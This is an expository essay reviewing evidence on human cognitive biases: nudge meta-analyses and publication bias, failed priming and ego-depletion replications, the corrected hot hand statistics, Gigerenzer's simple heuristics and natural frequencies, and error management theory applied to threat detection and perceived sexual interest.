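A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented that leaves people free to choose, such as enrolling employees in a pension scheme unless they opt out. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularized the idea in 2008, and governments set up teams to apply it. Nudges are supposed to work because people have biases, so their success looked like evidence that the biases matter outside the laboratory.

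The largest meta-analysis of nudging is by Stephanie Mertens and colleagues (2022). *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* describes it as covering over 200 studies and more than 440 effect sizes. The average effect was *d* = 0.43. A few months later, Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. Some of their statistical models estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published. Others checked whether small studies reported larger effects than big ones, as would happen if small studies with weak results went unpublished. Averaging the models, with most weight given to those that fitted the data best, reduced the estimated average effect from 0.43 to 0.04.

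The title of that paper slightly overstates its results. The corrected data fitted an average effect of zero about as well as a real one, so they didn't settle whether nudges work on average. When Maier and colleagues used only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, and the evidence favoured a real effect by about three to one. The evidence was much clearer for nudges that only give people information, with odds of about 34 to one against any average effect. The effects also varied widely, so some nudges may work well even if the average one doesn't. Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, likewise warned against relying on the average.

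Defaults, such as automatic enrolment, are among the more likely exceptions. The 2023 paper *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* estimates their effect at 0.58, but this is based on only 14 results, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00.

Government trials provide a cleaner test, because Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos obtained the full record of two American nudge teams, including the failures. *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research* reports that across their 126 randomised trials, with 23 million people, nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points. The average in academic journals was 8.7 points. A rise of 1.4 points means 14,000 extra people in every million, which is worth having when it takes little more than rewording a letter. But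 it is weak evidence that governments can easily steer people by their biases.

The biases could be real despite the small effects. People who receive a reworded letter have other things to attend to, and many never open it, whereas participants in a framing experiment have only the question to consider.

### Priming, smiling and willpower

The biggest replication failures involve social priming, the idea that a passing hint can change how people behave without their noticing. In the best-known study, published in 1996, John Bargh and colleagues had students unscramble sentences containing words associated with old age, and the students then walked more slowly down the corridor. In another study, people who had thought about professors did better at trivia than people who had thought about football hooligans. A third study tested facial expression instead, and found that people who held a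 pen between their teeth, which forces a sort of smile, rated cartoons as funnier.

Marcus relied on all three, and *Gary Marcus's Kluge and the benchmark of perfection* lists them among the experiments in his book that have not replicated. Collins adds that the words about old age did slow people down when the person timing them knew the experiment's purpose. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues found this in 2012, after they had timed people with infrared sensors and seen no slowing. Groups of laboratories later repeated the other two studies and found practically no difference in trivia scores or in how funny the cartoons seemed. The idea behind the pen study still has some support, because people who copied a smiling face felt a little happier in a large international project that reported in 2022, but the project's evidence for the pen itself was inconclusive.

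The Many Labs projects found the same thing with other hints. In one study, people answered political questions after looking at four photographs, two of which showed an American flag. The original experimenters had found that the flag made people more conservative, but it had no effect among 4,896 Americans. A faint picture of $100 bills behind a questionnaire, which was supposed to make people more supportive of their society, also had no effect. In the original study of moral cleansing, which had 27 participants, people found soap and similar products more appealing after copying out a story about sabotaging a colleague. In the replication, which had 7,001, the average rating was 3.95 out of 7 whichever story people had copied.

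Two of Marcus's other examples now look weaker. One is the study of students' happiness and their dates. The 2018 project repeated a similar study, which asked people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life overall. In the original, the correlation between the answers was 0.67 when the relationship question came first and 0.32 when it came second. In the repeat, with 7,460 people, the correlations were 0.38 and 0.44, so the order made little difference, and the small difference was in the opposite direction.

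The other example is the word list that was supposed to change readers' opinion of Donald. In 2018 Randy McCarthy and colleagues coordinated a replication of a similar experiment, in which people unscrambled sentences about hostile behaviour before judging a man also called Donald. The sentences had almost no effect. That doesn't refute Marcus's demonstration, in which the reader deliberately memorises the words, but the demonstration isn't clear evidence of a fault in human memory until someone has repeated it on a similar scale.

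Ego depletion, the theory that self-control draws on a limited supply, has also replicated poorly. It predicts that resisting a biscuit leaves less willpower for the next task. Two teams, led by Martin Hagger in 2016 and Kathleen Vohs in 2021, each coordinated experiments in many laboratories and found that a small effort at one task had close to zero effect on self-control in the next.

One failed replication in the 2018 project bears on the idea that the mind has two systems, one quick and one deliberate. In a 2007 study of 41 people, those who read logic puzzles in a faint, awkward font got more of them right. The proposed explanation was that struggling to read made people switch to careful thinking. In the closest replication, 2,580 people did equally well with either font. This result doesn't refute the idea of two systems, but it undermines the claim that hard-to-read text triggers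 the slower one.

### The hot hand

Basketball players and fans have long believed that a player who has just made several shots is more likely to make the next. In 1985 Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Tversky tested this belief and concluded that it was an illusion. They argued that people see streaks in random sequences, much as gamblers do. The hot hand fallacy became a favourite example of irrationality, partly because professional players and coaches refused to accept the result.

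Gilovich and his colleagues had 26 college basketball players each take up to 100 shots from a distance at which they would make about half. On average, the players made 49 per cent of their shots after three or more hits in a row, and 45 per cent after three or more misses. The difference was too small to rule out chance, so the researchers concluded that a player's earlier shots did not affect the chance of making the next one.

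But Miller and Sanjurjo (2018) proved in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* that the comparison was biased against finding a hot hand. In their simplest example, someone flips a fair coin three times, writes down each flip that comes straight after a head, and works out what share of those were heads. There are eight equally likely sequences.

| Sequence | Flips that follow a head | Share of heads among them |
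|---|---|---|
| TTT | none | – |
| TTH | none | – |
| THT | T | 0 |
| HTT | T | 0 |
| THH | H | 1 |
| HTH | T | 0 |
| HHT | H, T | 1/2 |
| HHH | H, H | 1 |

In the first two sequences there is nothing to write down. The average share over the other six is

(0 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 1/2 + 1) / 6 = 5/12,

or about 42 per cent, although the coin is fair.

The flips are independent, and the third column is consistent with that. The second column contains eight flips, and four of them are heads, as expected. The bias comes from calculating a share for each sequence and then averaging the shares. HHH has two flips that follow a head, both of them heads, but it counts no more in the average than HTT, which has only one such flip, a tail. The average therefore gives too little weight to heads that come in clusters.

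Miller and Sanjurjo show that a seller could make money from this by charging $5 for a ticket on four flips of a fair coin. The ticket pays $10 if more than half of the flips that follow a head are heads, and nothing if fewer than half are. If exactly half are, or if no flip follows a head, the seller starts again. Six of the ten sequences that settle the bet lose and four win, so the ticket is worth only $4, even though the bet looks fair.

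Gilovich and his colleagues calculated a percentage for each player and then averaged them, so their test had the same flaw. The bias is smaller in longer sequences but larger for longer streaks. For someone who takes 100 shots and always has a 50 per cent chance, the expected gap between the percentage after three hits and the percentage after three misses is minus 8 points rather than zero. The players' gap of plus 4 points was therefore 12 points higher than expected without a hot hand.

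Miller and Sanjurjo corrected the figures for each player separately and found that players shot an average of 13 percentage points better after hits than after misses. That is about the difference between the median three-point shooter and the best one in professional basketball. The standard error was 4.7 points, so the true gap could reasonably be anything from about 4 to 22 points. Of the 25 players whose figures allowed the comparison, 19 shot better after hits.

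The same correction changes the results of other studies. One team had repeated the experiment with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each, and found a gap of minus 2 points. The bias with so few shots is minus 20 points, so the corrected gap is about plus 18. In 28 years of the NBA's three-point contest, 33 players had taken at least 100 shots, and their average gap was 8 points after correction. Two other experiments gave gaps of 7 and 4 points. Data from real games are harder to interpret, because defenders guard a player more closely once he starts scoring.

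People might still believe in the hot hand too strongly. *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* (2019) describes a formal version of the fallacy in which people see a streak and overestimate how much one outcome depends on the last. Finding a real hot hand doesn't rule out this error, because that would require comparing the size of the effect with the size fans expect. Some evidence suggests that people who know the game can detect a hot hand. In the 1985 study, players had bet on each other's shots, and when Miller and Sanjurjo pooled the bets, they found that the shooters' hit rate was about 7 percentage points higher when the bettors had predicted a hit. In another experiment, semi-professionals ranked their teammates by how much they improve during a streak, and the rankings agreed fairly well with shooting results they hadn't seen.

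For over thirty years, psychologists cited belief in the hot hand as proof of poor statistical intuition, although the belief was at least partly right. Their own intuition had led them to judge it against an incorrect statistical standard. Miller and Sanjurjo say that nearly everyone they asked, including researchers, expected the share of heads after a head to average one-half.

### From a reliable effect to its cause

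Marcus can no longer use the evidence that a few words or a picture of a flag will change what people do. That evidence had suggested a mind so loosely put together that almost anything could sway it. Collins thinks Marcus could still find enough sound experiments to make his point if he were writing today. Anchoring, framing and the Linda problem would all be available, and anyone who defends the brain's design has to account for them.

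Even an error found in every culture need not have evolved, because it could come from something that people everywhere learn. The evidence that these effects are universal is also limited. In their 2018 project, Klein and colleagues found that their results depended far more on which effect they were testing than on where they tested it. But *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* calculated that the project had little power to detect cultural differences, so the absence of large ones is only weak evidence that the effects are the same everywhere.

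A replication also measures the size of an effect without identifying its cause. Anchoring would keep replicating whether it was a sensible shortcut or a fault that evolution never removed.

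## The argument that simple rules suit an uncertain world

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer accepts that people rely on shortcuts, but he denies that this makes them irrational. Gigerenzer (2018) complains that when researchers found people departing from the theory of rational choice, they blamed the human mind rather than the theory. He thinks some of the famous errors come from how experimenters word their questions. He also argues that when nobody knows the odds, a rule that ignores most of the information can predict better than one that uses all of it.

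### Simon and satisficing

Gigerenzer built on the work of Herbert Simon, the American economist and psychologist who introduced the idea of bounded rationality in the 1950s. As Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026) explain in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, Simon thought people try to be rational but have limited knowledge, time and computing capacity, so they look for a solution that is good enough, which he called satisficing.

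Someone looking for a flat might decide to take the first one that costs under $1,500 a month and is within half an hour of work. She would have to see every flat in the city to be sure of getting the best one, and by then other people would have rented most of them.

Simon compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the limits of the mind as one blade and the structure of the environment as the other. Gigerenzer's *ecological rationality*, which emphasises the second blade, is the view that a rule is good or bad only relative to the environment in which it is used. The flat-hunter's rule works well in a city where dozens of flats come up every week, but in a village with three vacancies she might as well see them all. Simon's satisficer accepts a worse flat to save time, but Gigerenzer goes further and thinks that a simple rule sometimes gives a better answer than a complicated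 one, even when time is unlimited.

### Percentages and counts

His argument about wording is easiest to follow with a medical example. Of the women aged 40 who attend routine screening, 1 per cent have breast cancer. A woman with cancer has an 80 per cent chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6 per cent chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer? By Bayes' rule, the probability is

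(0.01 × 0.8) / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.096) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 0.078,

or 7.8 per cent. When David Eddy put a similar question to 100 doctors, 95 of them said between 70 and 80 per cent.

The problem is much easier in whole numbers. Out of every 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer, which is again 7.8 per cent.

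Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, argue that the second version suits the mind because people and animals have always learned from cases as they met them. Psychologists call counts built up this way natural frequencies. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage imagine an old doctor in a society without writing who has seen 1,000 people, 10 of them with a certain disease. To judge what a symptom means, she only has to remember how many people had the symptom with the disease and how many had it without. She can ignore the base rate, which would be a serious mistake in the taxi problem, because the disease's rarity has already affected both counts.

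Percentages came into common use only in the nineteenth century, so evolution can't have prepared anyone for them. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage compare the usual experiments to entering Roman numerals into a pocket calculator. The calculator would produce nonsense, but that wouldn't prove it couldn't multiply.

They tested the idea on 60 students at the University of Salzburg, none of whom knew Bayes' rule. The students worked through 15 problems, including the ones about mammograms and taxis. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's written working showed a valid method. Students got 16 per cent of answers correct when the problems used percentages and 46 per cent when they used counts.

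Counts saved the students some arithmetic, such as working out that 80 per cent of 10 women is 8, but this explains only part of the improvement. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage also tested two other versions of each problem. One gave percentages with the multiplication already done, stating that 10.3 per cent of women test positive and 0.8 per cent both test positive and have cancer. The share of correct answers rose to 28 per cent with these percentages, and to 50 per cent when the same two facts were given as counts.

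Later experiments confirmed the benefit, but scores were much lower. An early version of McDowell and Jacobs's meta-analysis, *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (2016), covered 90 effects from 30 papers. In the full version, published in 2017, about 4 per cent of people solved such problems when given probabilities and about 24 per cent when given natural frequencies.

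Many people still fail when given counts. Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, found that many converted the counts back into probabilities and so had to do the harder calculation. They suggest that the students had picked up this habit in German schools, which teach statistics mainly through probabilities. Other people may find numbers difficult. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave a questionnaire to 342 college students and found that counts mostly helped those who were already good with numbers. This is a problem for an evolutionary explanation, because if evolution had fitted every mind to counts, the less numerate should have benefited too.

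A rival explanation, which psychologists call the nested sets account, is that counts help only by making it obvious which group is inside which. The 8 women are among the 10 with cancer, and the 10 are among the 1,000. If so, a good diagram should also help, and diagrams do. In *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, a tree diagram raised the success rate from 6 to 22 per cent when the problem used probabilities, and from 42 to 60 per cent when it used counts. People who solved the problem typically took about ten minutes with probabilities in plain text, but only three with a tree of counts.

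Fenwick and colleagues treat the two accounts as complementary. They add that training improves performance with either format, and that a small minority of people solve the percentage version without help. The evidence that evolution gave us a special ability to handle counts is therefore weak. But Gigerenzer and Hoffrage were right that failing with percentages doesn't prove the mind can't combine a base rate with new evidence. Evolutionary mismatch explains the errors of people who succeed once they see the counts better than bad design does, but the format doesn't explain the errors of the three-quarters who fail either way.

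### Counting women like Linda

Asking people for counts also reduces the error about Linda, the outspoken philosophy graduate whom most students judged more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, reports that the error rate falls from about 85 per cent to 20 per cent or less when people estimate how many women like her fit each description.

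He gives two reasons for not calling the original answers a fallacy. First, "probable" can mean "plausible" in ordinary English, and people who have just read about Linda's politics reasonably look for a meaning that makes the description relevant. Second, some statisticians hold that the laws of probability apply only to repeated events, and so not to a question about one particular person.

The second reason isn't very convincing. Over half of Tversky and Kahneman's students still chose the wrong statement when they could bet on it. A bet that Linda is a bank teller wins in every case where a bet that she is a feminist bank teller wins, and people don't need probability theory to see which is better. The first reason is stronger because it leads to a prediction. If people have misunderstood the question, clearer wording should remove the error.

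Gigerenzer also complains that the heuristics are too vague to test. When people neglect base rates, researchers say that they judged by resemblance, and when people give base rates too much weight, researchers can say that they anchored on them. Because the heuristics can explain either result, they don't predict which one will occur.

Kahneman and Tversky replied in the same issue of *Psychological Review*. They thought that counts help mainly when one person estimates both numbers, because that person can easily notice that one group contains the other. So they asked one group of students to estimate the number of "bank tellers" and another to estimate the number of "bank tellers and active feminists". The second group's average estimate was higher. Gigerenzer answered that nobody in such an experiment contradicts themselves, since nobody gives both estimates. He also denied claiming that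 counts eliminate all errors, and said the point was to explain when they do eliminate errors.

Hertwig had worked with Gigerenzer on the Linda problem. Before his joint experiments with Kahneman, he tested his suspicion about the word "and" on students in Munich. He asked groups of 30 students to estimate how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a description. The average estimate was 132 for "bank tellers" and 337 for "bank tellers and active feminists", but only 125 for "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Some students may have taken "bank tellers and active feminists" to mean everyone who was either.

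Hertwig and Kahneman ran joint experiments with Mellers as arbiter. The main test used a new phrase, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement", which can only refer to women who are both. Hertwig predicted that this wording would remove the conjunction error, and Kahneman predicted that it wouldn't. The table gives students' average estimates of how many out of 100 women like Linda fit each description. Each figure comes from a separate group of students.

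| Other categories to estimate | "Bank tellers" | Joined by "and" | Joined by "and are" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One (high-school teachers) | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Five, ranked first | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first experiment supported Kahneman, because the clear phrase produced as large an error as the ambiguous one. Hertwig then proposed removing the question about teachers. The error disappeared for the clear phrase and remained for the ambiguous one, as he had predicted. For the third experiment, Kahneman added five other categories, and the error appeared with both phrases.

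Neither man had expected this pattern. They agreed that the extra categories had led people to compare one with another, but disagreed about the effect. Kahneman thought comparison encouraged people to judge by resemblance, while a single question made them read the words carefully. Hertwig pointed out that the extra categories had lowered the estimate for bank tellers and hardly changed the one for women who were both. An experimenter could therefore produce or remove the error by choosing which categories to add. In the end Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes override resemblance. When Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the work twenty years later, the results for Linda favoured Kahneman.

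Misunderstanding therefore explains only some of the error. But people evidently can take into account that both conditions must hold, at least when they give their full attention to a single clear phrase. Their usual mistake looks more like a habit of judging by resemblance than a lack of ability.

### Deciding on one cue

Gigerenzer's other argument concerns problems that rewording can't solve, because nobody knows the probabilities. A casino gambler can calculate the odds of every bet, but someone buying a house or hiring an employee has to guess from a few past cases, and the future may not resemble them.

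The rule Gigerenzer has studied most in such situations is take-the-best, which he and Daniel Goldstein proposed in 1996. It chooses between two options using cues, which are facts that tend to go with the right answer. A cue's validity is the share of correct choices it gives when the two options differ on it. Suppose the task is to pick the larger of two cities, and the cue is having a top football team. If the city with a team is larger in 87 of 100 pairs where only one city has a team, the cue's validity is 87 per cent.

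Imagine a traveller who has to guess which of two foreign cities, Arlen or Borva, has more people. He knows four facts about each.

| Cue | Validity | Arlen | Borva |
|---|---|---|---|
| National capital | 100% | no | no |
| Top football team | 87% | yes | no |
| Express train station | 78% | no | yes |
| University | 71% | no | yes |

He starts with the most valid cue. Neither city is the capital, so he goes on to the next cue. Arlen has a football team and Borva doesn't, so he stops and answers Arlen. He never considers the station or the university, so nothing he knows about them can change his answer.

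A different simple rule, called tallying, counts the cues in favour of each city and treats them equally. It would choose Borva by two to one. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives each cue its own weight and adds up the weights. It might well choose Borva too, depending on the weights.

### Why ignoring information can help

The traveller has to estimate how much weight to give each cue from the cities he has already come across, and his estimates may be poor. If he knew the exact weights, he would do better to use everything he knows.

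Statisticians divide the expected error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias, in this statistical sense, is how far a method's average prediction across many different samples would be from the true value. Variance is how much the predictions would change from sample to sample. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict.

An invented example shows how bias and variance, the two controllable parts of the error, trade off. An estate agent who is new to a town predicts house prices from floor area alone. This leaves out other things that affect price, so the predictions have a bias of 3 (in thousands of dollars), which adds 9 to the squared error. The variance is 40 divided by the number of past sales the agent has seen. A colleague who also uses six other features has no bias, but must estimate many more quantities from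 the same sales, so the variance is 200 divided by the number of sales. Noise adds 10 to the squared error in both cases.

| Past sales seen | Floor area only | All seven features |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 + 4 + 10 = 23 | 0 + 20 + 10 = 30 |
| 100 | 9 + 0.4 + 10 = 19.4 | 0 + 2 + 10 = 12 |

After 10 sales, the agent who ignores six features makes better predictions than the colleague, because with so few sales the colleague's more complicated method fits chance patterns that don't hold across the town. The colleague overtakes at about 18 sales and is well ahead by 100.

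The formula is exact for numerical predictions. For a choice between two options, the terms combine in a more complicated way, but unstable estimates are still a problem. Regression estimates a weight for every cue while allowing for overlap between cues. Take-the-best ignores the overlap and needs only the order of the cues, which changes less from sample to sample.

### A contest on 20 data sets

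In 1999 Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this on 20 real data sets, with subjects ranging from house prices and school drop-out rates to the number of eggs laid by fish. The task was always to say which of two items had the higher value. They measured fit by testing each method on the same items it had learned from, and prediction by training it on half the items and testing it on the other half. A fourth method, Minimalist, also based each decision on a single cue but tried the cues in random order.

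| Method | Average cues looked up | Correct when fitting | Correct when predicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| Minimalist | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression best fitted the data used to train it, but its accuracy fell by nine percentage points on new items, compared with four for each of the other methods. Take-the-best predicted the new items most accurately, although it looked up less than a third as many cues as regression.

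This result was surprising, and it undermines the assumption that a rational mind must weigh all the evidence. But take-the-best beat regression by only three correct answers in every hundred, and the researchers had put regression at a disadvantage by reducing each cue to a yes or a no. When they supplied the original numbers, regression did as well as take-the-best. Minimalist came last despite looking up the fewest cues, which suggests that take-the-best did well because of which information it ignored, rather than how much.

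### Between the heuristic and the full calculation

Ordinary regression is also a fairly easy opponent, since statisticians have known for decades that it does badly on small samples. A common remedy is ridge regression, which looks for weights that fit the data but adds a penalty for large ones. It minimises

sum of squared errors + θ × (sum of squared weights),

where θ sets the strength of the penalty. If θ is zero, the result is ordinary regression. As θ increases, the data have less influence on the weights.

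In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief about the weights, and a larger θ means a more confident belief. Parpart, Jones and Love (2017), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, used this connection to show that tallying and take-the-best are both limiting cases of Bayesian inference. For tallying, suppose someone knows which way each cue points and starts out believing that all the cues count about equally. Data will soon replace a weak belief with separate weights, but no amount of data can change an infinitely strong one, so the person simply counts cues. Take-the-best results from a different infinitely strong prior, which lets the most valid available cue decide the answer.

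Models with priors of moderate strength lie between each heuristic and ordinary regression. If the weights estimated from the data for three cues are 5, 3 and 1, regression would use those figures, tallying would in effect use 3, 3 and 3, and a model halfway between them would use 4, 3 and 2. In all of Parpart and colleagues' simulations, intermediate models performed better than the extremes, so giving doubtful information less weight worked better than discarding it.

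The result of the 1999 contest stands, because the heuristics can still beat ordinary regression, but the explanation changes. On Parpart and colleagues' account, a heuristic succeeds because its built-in assumptions roughly match the environment, not because it is simple. Gigerenzer could accept the part about matching, which is close to what he means by ecological rationality, but he would have to give up the stronger suggestion that less information is better even for a mind with unlimited computing power. An intermediate model does take more computation, since it has to weigh every cue and choose a suitable strength for the prior. The heuristic may still suit a brain better for that reason, but the argument would then rest on the brain's limited computing power rather than on uncertainty.

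### Knowing which rule to use

If every rule suits only some environments, a person needs several rules and some way of choosing between them. Gigerenzer calls this collection of rules an adaptive toolbox. The idea is similar to Minsky's belief that a mind copes by having many methods, although Gigerenzer's rules are supposed to fit their tasks well.

Bhui and colleagues cite the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which no method is best in every environment. Take-the-best suits a world where one cue is far more useful than the rest, while tallying suits one where the cues are about equally useful. A person could try to work out which kind of world this is, but would first have to decide how much thought to give that question, then how much to give that decision, and so on without end. Bhui and colleagues conclude that some part of the system must be fixed, or it could never start.

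People can learn partly from experience which strategy to use. In experiments that Jörg Rieskamp and Philipp Otto published in 2006, people who received feedback gradually moved towards whichever strategy had the higher payoff, take-the-best or weighing all the cues. But in the same year Arndt Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer reported that people who had learned one strategy often kept to it after the payoffs changed to favour another. Bhui and colleagues also point out that some environments give late, partial or misleading feedback. For example, a manager who never sees how rejected applicants would have performed can use a bad hiring rule for a whole career without finding out.

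The choice of rule also depends on what people know about the cues. In *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022) built a model that discovers heuristics by being trained on many related problems. It predicts that people will base their decisions on a single cue if they know how the cues rank, weigh all the cues equally if they know only which way each one points, and learn a separate weight for each cue if they know neither. People's choices in three experiments agreed with these predictions.

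Learning how to rank the cues may be the hard part. Michael Dougherty and colleagues objected in 2008 that take-the-best looks simple only because someone has already put the cues in order. Gigerenzer and Goldstein's original test used nine cues for the 83 largest German cities, which form 3,403 pairs, so calculating every cue's validity would take over 30,000 comparisons. People might manage with a rough order, or learn one from others, but finding the order is still part of the work the rule requires.

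The most recent research has moved towards training and expertise. Fenwick and colleagues propose that people solve problems like the mammogram one with tools based on counts, diagrams, causes or formal probability, and learn through practice when to use each. Their account would explain why numerate people do better with both formats. But it is still largely a research plan, and their evidence that mathematically trained people do well with percentages comes from their own unpublished study. They want to compare experts with novices and record the steps each group takes.

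Without such evidence, ecological rationality may be open to the criticism that Gigerenzer made of the heuristics-and-biases programme. If a rule works, its defenders can say that it fits the environment, and if it fails, they can blame the experimenter for choosing an unnatural environment. To avoid this, researchers have to describe the environment before they test the rule, as Anderson and Schooler did for memory. The 20 data sets are real, but they aren't a representative sample of the decisions people face. Until someone collects such a sample, nobody can say how often a single good cue is enough.

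## The argument that natural selection favours some biases

Gigerenzer defends simple rules because they often give the right answer, but some evolutionary psychologists defend habits that give the wrong answer more often than necessary. Natural selection favours habits that help an animal leave descendants, even if they make it wrong more often. Some mistakes do far more harm than others, so an animal may do best by often making a minor mistake if that means it rarely makes a serious one.

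### When to run from a noise

Suppose an animal hears a noise that may have come from a predator. If it runs and there is no predator, the false alarm costs it *F*. If it stays and there is a predator, the miss costs it *M* more than running would have. Let *p* be the probability of a predator. The expected cost of running needlessly is (1 − *p*)*F*, and the expected cost of staying wrongly is *pM*. The animal should run when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means when

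*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the animal should run only when a predator is more likely than not to be present. The threshold falls as a miss becomes more harmful relative to a false alarm. It is 25 per cent if a miss is three times as harmful, 10 per cent if it is nine times as harmful, and 1 per cent if it is 99 times as harmful.

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with a detector that reacts to burnt toast so that it won't miss a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might be a lion. Running away uses 100 calories, whether or not the lion is there, and always works. An attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000 calories. *F* is therefore 100, and *M* is 9,900 because an animal that stays saves the 100 calories it would have used to run. The threshold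 is 100/10,000, or 1 per cent.

Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of the animal's flights will be false alarms. That is true only if every noise is exactly at the threshold, but most alarms can be false even when the danger is well above it. Take 100 noises that each have a 2 per cent chance of being a lion. An animal that runs from all of them uses 10,000 calories and runs unnecessarily about 98 times. An animal that ignores them all is wrong only about twice, but it loses 20,000 calories in the two attacks. Natural selection would therefore favour the first animal, even though it makes far more mistakes.

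The same reasoning applies to coughing, vomiting, pain and anxiety, which usually do little harm compared with what they prevent. Doctors can often suppress them safely because so many episodes are unnecessary. But Nesse warns that suppressing a cough too much after surgery can lead to pneumonia.

### From alarms to beliefs

Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, extended this reasoning to what people believe about each other. According to their theory, when one kind of error has been more harmful than another throughout a species' evolution, selection favours making more of the less harmful kind. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, expect people to be fearful where missing a danger could kill them, but hopeful where trying risks little and success would bring a large benefit.

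Haselton and Nettle collected many biases that seem to fit. People judge a sound that is getting louder to be closer than an equally distant one that is getting quieter, which gives them extra time to get out of the way. In experiments that pair pictures with electric shocks, people overestimate how often the shocks came with snakes or spiders, but not with flowers or even damaged electrical outlets. In another experiment, people watched someone fill two containers from the same box of sugar, but still preferred the one labelled "table sugar" to the one labelled "NOT sodium cyanide".

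To apply the threshold to evidence, we also need to know how common the danger is. Suppose that nine out of ten long, thin objects in the grass are sticks and one is a snake, and that missing a snake costs 50 times as much as jumping away from a stick. By Bayes' rule, a person should jump if

(probability of the evidence if it is a snake) / (probability of the evidence if it is a stick) > 9 × 1/50 = 0.18.

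So the person should jump even if a stick is five times as likely as a snake to look like that. At the threshold, the chance of a snake is only 1 in 51, which matches the formula *F*/(*F* + *M*).

Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if the threshold for this ratio is 1. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that a threshold of 1 is unbiased only when the two possibilities are equally common. Someone who used it to tell snakes from sticks would neglect the base rate, as most people do in the taxi problem.

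### Do men overestimate women's interest?

The most heavily tested application of the theory concerns sexual interest. In 1982 the psychologist Antonia Abbey published an experiment in which a man and a woman who had never met talked while another man and woman secretly watched. The men saw more sexual interest in the women than the women did. *The Relationship Between Men's Self-Perceived Attractiveness and Ratings of Women's Sexual Intent* (2025) repeats an anecdote from Abbey's paper in which she and some friends chatted to two men at a bar and had to leave the table because the men had misunderstood.

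Haselton and Buss argue that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest because the opposite mistake did more harm to our ancestors' chances of reproducing. A man who pursued an uninterested woman lost some time and effort, while a man who overlooked an interested one lost a chance to have a child. A woman who trusted a man too readily might have to raise a child alone, so Haselton and Buss predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, a bias that nobody had yet documented.

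They tested both predictions on 289 students, who rated what 15 dating behaviours, such as holding hands, would reveal about a person's intentions. The scale ran from −3 to 3. Men rated women's sexual interest at 1.02 on average, but women rated their own at 0.13. Women rated men's interest in commitment at 1.21, but men rated their own at 1.65. Both differences were in the predicted direction.

Haselton and Buss also predicted that men would see less sexual interest in their sisters than in other women, since they had no mating opportunity to miss. In ratings by 59 men, sisters averaged −1.03 and other women 0.02, as predicted. But women also saw less interest in their brothers than in other men, and the difference was larger, with averages of −0.50 and 1.37. The theory hadn't predicted that, so the result for sisters may only mean that people dislike thinking about their siblings' sex lives.

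In later experiments, people judged real partners. In *The Misperception of Sexual Interest* (Perilloux, Easton and Buss, 2012), 96 men and 103 women held a series of three-minute conversations and then rated their own and each partner's sexual interest on a seven-point scale. Men overestimated women's interest by an average of 0.78 points, and women underestimated men's by 0.97.

Both studies, however, measured a woman's interest by her own report. If women understate their interest, men who judge it accurately will seem to overestimate it. Haselton and Buss had foreseen this problem and, in another part of their study, also asked women to rate other women's interest. Men rated women's interest at 0.12, women rated other women's at −0.34, and women rated their own at −1.69. Men's ratings were less than half a point above women's ratings of other women, while women rated themselves 1.35 points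 below other women.

Perilloux and Robert Kurzban investigated this larger gap in *Do Men Overperceive Women's Sexual Interest?* (2015). Men gave the same ratings when they had an incentive to be truthful, and women thought that other women understated their intentions. Perilloux and Kurzban concluded that men might have accurate beliefs and still pursue women who probably aren't interested, because they lose little if they are rejected.

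Another possibility is that people assume others feel as they do. In *Sex Differences in Misperceptions of Sexual Interest* (2020), 1,226 speed-daters showed the usual difference between men and women, but it became negligible once the researchers controlled for the raters' own interest in their partners and their openness to casual sex. If men are more interested on average, this habit alone would lead them to overestimate women's interest and women to underestimate men's. Haselton and Buss could reply that selection produced the bias through this habit. But people also project when they have no mating opportunity to lose. According to *Love Through a Distorted Lens* (2026), women project their own tendencies onto other women, and so see romance in ambiguous meetings between a man and a woman.

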